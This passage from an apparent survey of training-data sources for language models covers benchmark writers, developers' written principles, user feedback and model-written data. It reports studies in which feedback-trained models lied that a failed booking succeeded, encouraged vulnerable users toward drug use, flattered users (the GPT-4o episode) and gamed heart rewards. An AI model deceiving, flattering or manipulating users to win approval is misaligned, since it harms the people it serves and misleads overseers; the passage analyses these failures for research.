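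Geva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older and much smaller language model, on each dataset. First they added a code identifying the writer to every example. If writers' habits gave no clue to the answer, the code shouldn't have helped. Then they trained BERT on examples from most of the writers and tested it on examples from five others. They repeated this with five different groups and compared each result with the result from a random split of the same size.

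| | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 5,457 | 11,096 | 402,517 |
| Writers | 84 | 132 | 380 |
| Accuracy without the writer's code | 52.2% | 53.6% | 82.9% |
| Accuracy with the code | 56.4% | 55.3% | 84.5% |
| Change on unseen writers, in points | −23.3 to −12.4 | −9.5 to +6.5 | −4.6 to +2.5 |

The code raised accuracy on all three, though the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance. BERT could also often identify an example's writer from the text alone. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was between 0.76 and 0.91 for each of CommonsenseQA's five most productive writers, but below 0.5 for MNLI's.

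The largest drops, on OpenBookQA, come from test sets of only about 45 to 130 questions, so their exact size is uncertain, but accuracy fell for all five groups. To check whether the unseen writers had simply written harder questions, Geva and colleagues held out one productive writer at a time, then moved 10% to 30% of that writer's examples into the training set without making it larger. Accuracy on the writer's remaining examples rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, for all five writers in both OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. If the questions had only been harder, a few examples from the same person should have made little difference. BERT may have learned the writers' favourite subjects as well as their phrasing, but neither would help with questions from somebody else. On MNLI, which had far more examples and a more even spread of writers, accuracy hardly changed.

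Current models know much more than BERT did, which should reduce the problem on questions with definite answers. In the formula above, the gap between the two tests is 27 points for a model that knows 40% of the answers and 4.5 points for one that knows 90%. Knowledge helps less when the label is a matter of judgement. Lin and colleagues' study of business proposals shows that a modern language model can learn something about a person's way of judging from a few of that person's scores. They were trying to reproduce individual judgement, so they didn't test whether such learning inflates a benchmark score.

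Geva and colleagues recommend using different people to write the training and test data. LIMA's researchers did this by splitting into two groups. Group A wrote the 200 training examples and 50 prompts for choosing the best version of the model, and Group B wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts. But the groups had been in close contact beforehand, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this left "certain shared priors" in the data. In a sample of 50 test prompts, 43 had a training example in a related format.

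This probably didn't create LIMA's advantage over Alpaca, because crowdworkers judged those comparisons and the models answered in free text, with no answer options to guess from. It may have exaggerated the advantage, since Group B's prompts were probably closer to LIMA's training data than to Alpaca's. Comparing the results on Group B's prompts with those on the other 70 test prompts, which came from Reddit, would give some idea of how much it did.

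The researchers agreed with each other on 78% of comparisons, and crowdworkers agreed with each other on 82%, counting half a point when only one judge called a tie. With 50 comparisons, the difference is too small to mean much, but it is no evidence that people judge a task more consistently when they designed it.

### Developers' written principles

Some developers also write documents describing how they want their models to behave in general. These documents are a kind of author-made data, and a model can use them to write or grade a very large number of training examples. A badly worded principle can therefore affect every example it applies to, rather than just one as a wrong label would, and generating more examples from the same text doesn't remove the error.

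Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the current version of its constitution, a 20,000-word statement of its principles, in January 2026. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss in *Scaling Laws* how the company uses it in both supervised and reinforcement learning. Askell says in Briefly's *A Q&A with Amanda Askell, the lead author of Anthropic's new 'constitution'* that a model invents situations in which the constitution might matter and works out what the document would recommend.

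According to the acknowledgements in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Askell wrote most of the text. Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections, including those on honesty and on the few things Claude must never do, and Chris Olah drafted much of the material on Claude's nature and psychology. Other colleagues, external reviewers and Claude models gave feedback, and in many cases the Claude models also supplied first-draft text.

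The models' comments on the constitution are weaker evidence than an outside reader's would be. In late 2025, a user got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values, and Askell confirmed that Anthropic had used the document in training (Willison, 2026). If the models that commented had learned from an earlier version of the constitution, their approval may partly reflect that training.

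Askell and colleagues believe that training a model on even a narrow behaviour can change its broader character. They say that a model trained to follow a rule of recommending professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the user. This is partly why they explain their reasons and mostly rely on judgement rather than strict rules, though they accept that rules make violations easier to identify.

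OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The version of 29 October 2026 centres on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Spec itself. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes a more collective process than Anthropic's. Dozens of employees had written parts of the text, anyone at the company could propose changes, and staff from several departments approved the final version. The contributors have different expertise, but they all work for the company that sells the model.

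To get outside views, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that they largely agreed with the Spec and that the company made changes where they didn't. OpenAI still decided which disagreements should change the text. It has also invited comments on the October version, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). The public can also help write principles from the start. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), which has several authors from Anthropic, presents a method for this that runs from choosing whom to ask to training a model on the resulting principles.

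In one such decision in October, OpenAI retired much of its style guidance and cut back, but didn't entirely remove, the instructions to love humanity and be curious, which had each had their own section. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that loving humanity isn't a matter of style. He also argues that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. If honesty, care and harm prevention all favour the same reply, an example can't show which should take priority when they conflict. Writers can easily miss this because they already know what they meant the example to teach. In March, OpenAI had said it wanted examples close to difficult decisions.

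OpenAI also writes tests of whether its models follow the Spec. It reports broad improvement over time, but notes that the tests slightly disadvantage older models because they use newer policies. These tests can find models that depart from OpenAI's reading of the text, but they're a poor check on whether other people would read it the same way. OpenAI wants the rules to be clear enough that one person can write an answer and another can tell whether it is acceptable. Because the Spec is public, two people unconnected to OpenAI could test this by judging the same answers against it and measuring their agreement with kappa. A low figure would mean that the text leaves much of the decision to whoever applies it, which in training is often another model.

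## Users of deployed models

People who use a deployed chatbot need the answers they ask for, while contractors and researchers mostly judge answers to questions they don't need answered themselves. Developers can collect users' prompts, explicit ratings from some users, such as a thumbs-up, and implicit signals, such as rephrasing the question, correcting the answer or leaving. The prompts are the most dependable of these, because users know what they want better than anyone else. A rating should reflect whether the answer was correct as well as whether it was what the user wanted, but many users ask because they don't know the answer.

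### Two public collections of conversations

Companies rarely publish their users' conversations, so researchers often rely on two public collections. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations from a free website where visitors could talk to one model or compare two side by side. Regular leaderboards of the models encouraged people to return, and visitors agreed to the release by accepting the terms of use. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for the conversations. Users had to accept a data agreement and then confirm in a second window that the data could be published.

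| | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 1,039,785 |
| Period | April to August 2023 | April 2023 to April 2024 |
| Internet addresses | 210,479 | 204,736 |
| Models | 25, with the open model Vicuna-13B in 49% of conversations | GPT-3.5 Turbo (76%) and GPT-4 (24%) |
| Average user message | 70 tokens | 296 tokens |
| Share in English | 78% | 53% |
| User messages that OpenAI's moderation filter flags | 3.1% (small sample) | 6.1% |

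Neither group of users resembles the general public. Zheng and colleagues report that most of their visitors were hobbyists and researchers trying out new models, and that most questions were about programming and software. Many visitors were testing the models' limits. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) finds that adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early in these sessions.

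WildChat ran on Hugging Face Spaces, a site where developers show off models, and people shared the link on Reddit forums. Zhao and colleagues think that IT workers and members of those forums are over-represented as a result. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, only 6.7% were about code, although they had expected many programming questions from these users, and 61.9% asked for help with writing or other tasks. Anonymity had a clearer effect. Users didn't need an account, and nearly nine in ten messages flagged by the moderation filter were sexual. A few people account for a lot of this material. One jailbreak prompt, meant to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, asks for erotic stories and appears 3,903 times from only 211 addresses.

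Smaller groups of users are also visible in the data. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for browsing both collections, shows a cluster of requests for Midjourney image-generation prompts in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

Free chatbots also receive automated messages. Zheng and colleagues found two topic clusters full of messages built on the same template, which scripts had probably submitted. A larger version of WildChat runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in daily conversations and new addresses late in the dataset, and excludes everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of this traffic. Developers who want up-to-date prompts therefore can't simply take the newest ones.

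### From a prompt to a training example

Before using such conversations for training, developers remove personal details, duplicates and scripted messages. They also decide what to do with sexual or abusive requests, pick out the useful prompts, and often replace the answers.

Each filter changes whose requests remain. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) kept only WildChat's 478,498 English conversations, or 46% of the total, then dropped those the chatbot had refused immediately and those tagged as adversarial, explicit or impossible to classify. That was reasonable for a study of ordinary English use, but a training set filtered the same way would have no Russian or Chinese prompts and very few abusive ones from which a model could learn to refuse.

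Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo score each prompt from 1 to 10 to find demanding ones. They checked the scores against users' votes comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4 won 52% of the votes on 50 high-scoring prompts but only 22% on 50 low-scoring ones, so its advantage hardly showed on trivial requests. The researchers used the scores to build a test, but selecting prompts this way is also useful for training, because a model learns little from trivial prompts such as greetings.

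The answers in these collections, even those users liked, are only as good as the models that wrote them. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model separately on two subsets, one of 45,000 conversations with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the other of 39,000 conversations with open models, chosen by users' votes. The model trained on the first subset scored 6.03 on MT-Bench, a chat test that GPT-4 grades out of 10, and the other scored 5.86. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, they scored 47.7% and 45.0%. Part of the gap may come from the amount of text, 33 million tokens against 19 million, but users voting between two weak answers can only pick the less weak one. This is a good reason to take the prompts from WildChat and have a newer model answer them, as Olmo 3's developers did.

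### Contractors who read ChatGPT conversations

Developers can also leave the judging to someone other than the user. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, describes one such arrangement from leaked OpenAI documents. Hundreds of contractors work with real ChatGPT prompts, in three steps:

1. The contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads the user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation.
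2. The contractor summarises what the user seems to be asking for.
3. The contractor rates and critiques several answers that ChatGPT has generated.

According to the instructions, answers should show an understanding of the user's intent, give accurate help, and sound clear, natural and suitably warm. Contractors also train ChatGPT to be less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter or agree with users) and not to present itself as human.

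This arrangement keeps the user's realistic prompt, but the person judging the answer is not the one it flatters. A contractor may still misread what the user wanted, a weakness Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged in InstructGPT. Writing the request down lets a reviewer notice a misreading, but nobody asks the user what they meant.

More background would help the contractor understand the request but also reveal more about the user. The dashboard sometimes shows a summary of the person's past ChatGPT use and, in some cases, where they live. Contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI first runs the conversations through a version of its Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information. OpenAI says the filter can miss unusual identifiers and ambiguous references, and can remove too much or too little from short texts. Under the guide, contractors must escalate any task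 that contains personal information, but they can do so only after seeing it.

At this scale, even a good filter misses many identifying details. If one conversation in ten contains such a detail and the filter misses 2% of those conversations, contractors would see 2,000 of them in every million. A filter is also unlikely to catch a story that identifies someone without naming them, such as one about a rare illness in a small town.

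Some of the users whose prompts Cox saw had asked ChatGPT to keep the content to itself, and a person who works with the prompts doubted that users imagine a contractor reading them. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review. WildChat obtained much clearer consent, but people may write differently when they know that strangers may read their messages. Its privacy protection is also incomplete. Zhao and colleagues used software to remove names, phone numbers and similar details, and replaced internet addresses with codes. They believe nobody could trace a conversation to an individual. But the codes and browser details could, as they note, let researchers link one user's conversations, which together reveal more about that person than any single conversation does.

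### Thumbs and hearts

A thumbs-up applies to a single answer, whereas InstructGPT's reward model and DPO learn from pairs. Developers can use a training method made for single answers labelled good or bad, or they can train a classifier to predict the rating. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a chatbot in commercial use, gives the usual formula for the classifier. If s is 1 when the user gave the signal and 0 when they didn't, and u(x, y) is the classifier's score for answer y in context x, training minimises

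−[ s log σ(u(x, y)) + (1 − s) log(1 − σ(u(x, y))) ].

A classifier trained on user feedback partly learns which conversations attract approval, regardless of the answer. This does little harm if developers use the classifier only to rank several answers to the same prompt. *CharacterFlywheel* did this, keeping the best-scoring answers for further training. It built classifiers for many signals, including emoji reactions and requests for a new answer, but in the end used only the ones for thumbs-ups and for continuing the conversation. The paper describes how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning as an open question.

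*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used the hearts that people can attach to answers from its Meta AI chatbot as training data. Only about 0.1% of answers get a heart. The researchers trained a classifier on a million examples, after raising the share with hearts to 10%. If all 100,000 of those hearts came from different answers, collecting them would have taken about 100 million answers.

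Every answer without a heart counted as a negative example, so a satisfied user who simply closed the window looked the same as one who had received a wrong answer. Hearts were concentrated in a few kinds of conversation, such as recommendations, personal writing and bonding with the chatbot, and users often gave them when saying goodbye. Systems with a thumbs-down button have a related problem, because satisfied and dissatisfied users may not rate equally often. If 80% of users are satisfied but rate 1% of the time, and dissatisfied users rate 3% of the time, only 57% of the ratings will be positive.

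The classifier predicted hearts well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts among real users. Han and colleagues then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with separate rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7), safety (0.3) and predicted hearts. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a weight of 0.1 on hearts produced 9.7% more hearts than a weight of zero, and 0.3 produced 28% more.

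Scores for helpfulness and safety fell in both versions, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. The classifier sometimes penalised justified refusals because users rarely give hearts to refusals. Filtering the data for this helped only slightly. When the researchers optimised too strongly for the reward, the model began ending answers with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" to get hearts. The most visible change in the versions they tested was a more positive, bubbly tone. At the usual rate of 0.1%, a 28% increase means 28 more hearts per 100,000 answers, so the training used feedback from very few users to change the tone for many.

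Han and colleagues defend hearts as a proxy for satisfaction with retention data. People whose share of hearts on their first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still using Meta AI in the second week. Returning suggests that people liked the service, but it is weak evidence that the answers were correct.

### What users do after an answer

Implicit signals are much more common than ratings, and developers can use them to learn what was wrong with a response. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for these signals in both public collections. They distinguished praise from four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, saying that the answer is wrong, saying how to correct it, and asking for missing information. They read 109 conversations closely and found feedback, most of it negative, in more than half of users' later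 messages in long conversations.

Two of the researchers independently labelled about half of the conversations. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on the kind of feedback. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because a user who asks for labels on a chart may be pointing out a fault or may just have thought of the next step. Silence is even harder to interpret, because people leave both when they have what they need and when they give up. A model trained to keep people talking could learn to hold back part of an answer.

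Millions of conversations are too many to label by hand, so Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini identify the messages that contained feedback. With their best instructions, it found only 36% of them, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback. A developer who trains on such labels has to contend with the labelling model's mistakes as well as the ambiguity of users' messages.

Praise was a particularly bad guide. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average in both collections, and in LMSYS-Chat-1M they were also the lowest in quality. Many came from people trying to jailbreak the model, who praised it when it complied. Liu and colleagues report that simply promoting answers that users praised and suppressing those they criticised can make a model worse.

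The researchers then tried using the content of complaints. For answers that had drawn negative feedback, a stronger model wrote two replacements, one from the user's original request alone and one from the request, the first answer and the complaint. A reward model compared the two. When it was given the complaint, it scored the replacement that used the complaint higher in 48% of cases, so the complaint gave no advantage. When it was given only the original request, the figure fell to 19%. Training on the replacements that used complaints improved results on the short questions in MT-Bench, but not on WildBench, which has longer and more complex tasks from WildChat users. Much of the gain in answer quality therefore came from the stronger model, which a developer could use without any feedback.

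*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) reports a more hopeful result from training a model on answers paired with written comments instead of scores. Average accuracy on mathematics tests rose from 27.0% to 35.3% with precise comments in the style of a professional reviewer, and to 32.8% with colloquial comments in the style of a user. But GPT-5-nano wrote both kinds of comment in a single reply, so both drew on the same mathematical ability. The experiment suggests that casual wording makes feedback only modestly less useful, but it doesn't test feedback from people who can't tell whether a proof is correct.

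Researchers have also looked for approval in whole communities instead of individual users. In *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, Gerard and Volkova (2026) collect answers that an online forum has accepted in similar discussions, and represent each text as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. A new answer scores well if many accepted answers lie near it, and these scores replace human preferences in training. Annotators, experts and model judges preferred the resulting models' answers to those from simpler methods. Gerard and Volkova warn that accepting a post is not the same as endorsing it or consenting to its use, and that the signal reflects the people most able or willing to take part. One of their tests involved support forums for eating disorders, where members may tolerate harmful advice without endorsing it.

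### Why approval is a poor measure of quality

A user who asks about a tax deadline usually can't tell that the answer is off by a month, and the penalty for missing the deadline comes long after they have rated the answer. Users also like answers that agree with them, and the two problems make each other worse.

Suppose users approve of 90% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones, because they notice few of the mistakes. Correct answers still have an advantage of 0.81 in the log odds of approval. If agreeing with the user adds 1 to the log odds, users will approve of a wrong answer that agrees with them 92% of the time, compared with 90% for a correct answer that doesn't. Users share this taste for agreement, like the shared taste in the earlier reward formula, so collecting more ratings doesn't remove its effect. Some users also give ratings in bad faith.

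The emotional-support study by Chi and colleagues directly compares lay preference with clinical training. The lay volunteers' majority missed 40% of the endorsement that both trained raters had found (see the section on experts). The 94 volunteers were looking for the behaviours using written definitions, which someone who presses thumbs-up on a comforting reply is not doing.

Carelessness doesn't fully explain the volunteers' ratings. They identified an answer's style 48% of the time, against 33% by chance, and their majority judgment matched the trained raters' in 86% of cases where both trained raters found no endorsement. They rated the friend style 2.93 out of 4 for desirability and the therapist style 2.67, a difference that could be due to chance. Training on these ratings might even slightly reward a model for endorsing more. The gap in endorsement between the friend and therapist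 styles was also wider for venting posts, which contained more distress, than for posts asking for advice.

Model judges came closer to the clinical raters than the volunteers did. On endorsement, two models' scores had kappas of 0.63 and 0.65 with the clinical raters' average, compared with 0.41 for the volunteers' average. The volunteers were judging replies to other people's problems, and someone in distress might react differently. With only 30 confirmed cases of endorsement, the true detection rate could plausibly be between 42% and 75%. Chi and colleagues didn't measure whether the endorsement harmed anyone.

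### Singling out easily influenced users

The average rating can hide harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (late 2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed how this could happen. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model talk with simulated users, played by other language models, who rated it thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on these ratings before the next round.

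Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting the model had to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The simulated users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see what the tool had done, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described a temptation such as drug use to a chatbot acting as a therapist and rewarded it for encouraging them to give in.

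Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the therapy setting reward such encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions, which implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It gave them this encouragement and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. This also happened when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, as long as something else set these users apart.

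Even a small group of vulnerable users can be enough for training to reward a model for treating them differently. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and that honest advice wins approval from 40% of them and 60% of other users, while encouragement wins approval from 90% of them and 10% of other users. Switching from honest advice to encouragement for everyone would lower average approval from 59.6% to 11.6%, but encouraging only the vulnerable users would raise it to 60.6%. Training therefore rewards the model for telling the groups apart, and a developer tracking average approval would see an improvement of one percentage point.

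The obvious remedies were unreliable. Adding standard safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the training set. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking task, the filtering stopped the model from lying, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users.

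These results come from small, older models and invented users, so they can't show how often such targeting happens in practice. Williams and colleagues admit that some of their settings were unrealistic, but argue that the result matters if even a small minority of real users give feedback this way. They also point out that a model usually has no information about a paid annotator, so it can't tailor its behaviour to that person's weaknesses. Project Lily has this protection because the contractor who rates an answer isn't the person described in the memory summary.

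### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-documented case with real users came a few months later, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the release began on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

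OpenAI trains such updates with reinforcement learning, using a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. This update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift. It called this an early assessment and didn't say how much each change had contributed.

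OpenAI had checked the update in four ways before releasing it.

| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Results generally looked good |
| Safety tests | Focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users; no release test measured sycophancy |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some said the model felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy |
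| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' unease. The user trial was a weak check on this change because OpenAI uses thumbs ratings as one of its measures in such trials, and the update had trained the model to earn good ratings. A model that had learned to please people at the expense of honesty would probably do well.

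OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, to train and instruct the model explicitly against sycophancy, and to let more users test updates before release. In its second account, OpenAI said it would treat issues such as deception, hallucination and personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release checks and planning an optional early trial for some updates.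 It also said it would give more weight to testers' impressions and announce small updates along with their known limitations.

The promise about long-term satisfaction is the least convincing of these, because someone may be pleased for months with a chatbot that confirms a false belief. Blocking a release when testers raise concerns addresses the failure more directly, since only the testers had noticed a problem.

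Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks any use of thumbs-up data is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI still considers the ratings often useful and says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Both views can be right, because a thumbs-down can identify a conversation worth examining even if rewarding every thumbs-up pushes the model towards whatever pleases people.

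### What users supply better than anyone else

Users of deployed models are by far the largest source of human data. Cox puts the number of ChatGPT users at more than 900 million, while about 30,000 professionals work on Mercor's platform each week. Users write prompts without pay, but filtering the prompts and protecting users' privacy costs money.

User data also shows how use is changing. OpenAI said one of the biggest lessons of the GPT-4o episode was how many people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. Researchers writing their own prompts could easily have missed this change. A public collection of user conversations loses this advantage as it ages. The main version of WildChat ends in April 2024, but Olmo 3 used it in late 2025.

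The best argument for user prompts is that they match how people use the model, which mattered a great deal in the InstructGPT experiments. Zhao and colleagues tested something similar by fine-tuning Llama 2 on the opening prompts of several datasets and measuring how well each version predicted the prompts in the others. The version trained on WildChat predicted the prompts in OpenAssistant and ShareGPT, two other collections of conversations, better than any version except the ones trained on those datasets.

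User prompts represent only people like those who wrote them. LMSYS-Chat-1M is much more informative about what hobbyists ask than about what nurses or farmers would ask. People may also stop using a chatbot that repeatedly fails them, and their requests then disappear from the data. A developer who trains only on current users' prompts may keep improving the model for those users while learning nothing about everyone else, so contractors or experts still have to write prompts for the missing groups.

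## How models write and grade training data

Models can write prompts for the groups that user data leaves out, answer prompts, and grade the answers. They produce far more than anyone could read, so developers rely on automatic checks to decide what to keep.

### How much data models now make

Models wrote every answer in the parts of Olmo 3's supervised data shown earlier, which make up about four fifths of the set. Older public datasets are similar. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Ma, Mizuki and colleagues, 2025) lists who wrote the prompts and answers in 12 of them, with 8.1 million examples in total. By its figures, people wrote about 73% of the prompts but less than 2% of the answers. Without OpenOrca, which supplies about half of the examples, people's share would be 43% of the prompts and still below 4%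 of the answers.

For the companies with the strongest models, the evidence on how much training data models write is indirect and mixed. Anthropic has models invent situations based on its constitution, but large developers also pay contractors and experts for a great deal of work. None of this shows what share of the data models write. Counting examples would also understate people's contribution, because one expert's rubric can be used to score hundreds of model-written answers.

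### Writing prompts from a few seeds, or none

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, started with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written, each with one worked example. They had GPT-3 expand this pool in a loop:

1. Show the model eight tasks from the pool, six by people and two by the model, and have it write new ones.
2. Ask the model whether each new task is a classification task, such as spotting bad grammar.
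3. Have the model write an input and an answer. For classification tasks it picks the answer first and then writes a matching input, because otherwise it tends to write inputs of only one class.
4. Discard tasks that overlap too much with existing ones, along with malformed examples, and add the rest to the pool.

The loop produced 52,445 tasks with 82,439 examples. One of the researchers checked 200 of them. The task made sense in 92% of cases, but the answer was acceptable in only 58%. The filter in step 4 tests only wording and format, so it couldn't have caught the bad answers.

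Even so, fine-tuning GPT-3 on this data raised its score on unseen language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT model. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3 mostly wrote irrelevant, repetitive text and didn't stop where it should. Much of the gain probably came from learning to give a short answer and then stop, which a model can learn even from wrong answers if they are in the right format. The same error rate would matter much more in data meant to teach medicine.

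*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) generated prompts without seed tasks. Developers train chat models on conversations in which a special marker opens the user's turn. A model trained this way, when given only the marker, continues with something a user might write. Xu and colleagues repeatedly sent the marker to two Llama 3 models and had each model answer the prompts it generated, which produced 4 million pairs of prompts and answers.

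These prompts reflect what a tuned model has learned to predict users will ask, which may differ from what they do ask. A safety model flagged less than 1% of the data as potentially harmful, so a model trained on it would learn little about refusing harmful requests. The ratings of prompt quality are weak evidence because they came from the smaller of the two models that wrote the prompts.

### A teacher's answers

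Developers often have a stronger model, the teacher, write the answers that a student model learns to reproduce, regardless of who wrote the prompts. Ma and colleagues took the opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, removed toxic ones and had Llama 3.1 405B answer the rest. One student, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 4.15 out of 10 on MT-Bench after training on the best of the original 2023 answers and 6.82 after training on the new ones.

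Changing the prompts made less difference. With the same teacher and 49,052 examples in each set, users' prompts gave a score of 6.20 and Magpie's gave 5.61. Part of this gap may come from selection, because Ma and colleagues used the highest-rated examples from a pool about nine times as large. In their main comparison, users' prompts beat Magpie's for three of four student models. So a developer with a good teacher but few real prompts can still make useful data, though real prompts seem to help.

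### Revising and comparing answers under written principles

A model can also improve its own answers if developers tell it what to look for. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used this to make Anthropic's models less harmful without any human labels for harmfulness. They wrote 16 short principles (the section on researchers covers who writes Anthropic's current ones) and proceeded as follows:

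1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to draw out something harmful.
2. The model criticises its answer under a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it. It does this four times, with a new draw each time.
3. The developers fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, together with ordinary helpful ones.
4. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model estimates the probability that each is the better one under a randomly chosen principle.
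5. The developers train a reward model on these comparisons and use it for reinforcement learning.

People still supplied much of the data. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the 182,831 harmful prompts, and the reward model also learned from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.

In step 5 the reward model learned from the judge's estimated probabilities, so pairs rated nearly even had little influence. This worked much better than recording only the winner. Bai and colleagues found that the written criticisms in step 2 were often inaccurate or overstated, and that large models did almost as well when they skipped the criticism and went straight to rewriting.

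Crowdworkers rated the final models as less harmful than models trained on human labels. However, the comparison favored the new models, because Bai and colleagues had told these raters to prefer answers that explain an objection over evasive ones, while the older human labels had probably rewarded evasion. With too much training, the new models also became preachy and told people who had asked about racism or terrorism that they were valued and cared for. The judge had no correct answer to compare such replies with, so it could only check them against a principle, which they seemed to satisfy.

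### What a check does to the data

When a correct answer exists, a developer can sample many answers to each prompt and train only on those that pass a check. Suppose a share p of the sampled answers are right, and the check passes a share a of the right answers and a share b of the wrong ones. The share of right answers among those kept is

p·a / ( p·a + (1 − p)·b ).

If 300 of 1,000 answers are right, a check that passes 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones keeps 285 right answers and 35 wrong ones, so 89% of the resulting data is right. If the check instead passes 40% of wrong answers, it keeps 280 of them, and only about 50% of the data is right.

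| Right before filtering | Check passes 5% of wrong answers | Check passes 40% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 97% | 78% |
| 30% | 89% | 50% |
| 10% | 68% | 21% |

The same check gives worse data on harder prompts, which are the ones a model has most to learn from. The weaker check keeps 565 of every 1,000 answers and the stricter one keeps 320, so a developer who only counts usable examples would wrongly choose the weaker check.

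Rejecting right answers does less damage than accepting wrong ones. A strict check that passes 60% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones gives data that is 96% right. The developer needs about 1.6 times as many samples to collect the same number of right answers, which is often affordable when a model writes them.

### Checks for mathematics, code and proofs

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of the errors that such checks make. Simple rules that compare a final answer in mathematics with an answer key are close to the very strict check above. At least 99% of the answers they accept are right, but on average they accept only 86% to 93% of right answers. For general science questions, that share falls to between 35% and 58%. A rule may reject "0.5" because the key has "1/2". In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were right. Settings also matter a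 great deal, as four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of equivalent answers.

One of the studies compared a rule with a language model for grading answers to the same mathematics test. The rule accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, while the model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. If 30% of the sampled answers were right, only 52% of the answers left after filtering with the model would be right.

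Tests for code more often err by accepting wrong programs, because a program can pass every test and still fail on some other input. A deliberate search found a fix that was known to be wrong but passed the tests on 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. Wrong fixes should pass less often when nobody is searching for them. But when models wrote more tests to close these gaps, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected a correct fix. This somewhat supports the Olmo team's decision to discard tests that a mostly successful solution failed.

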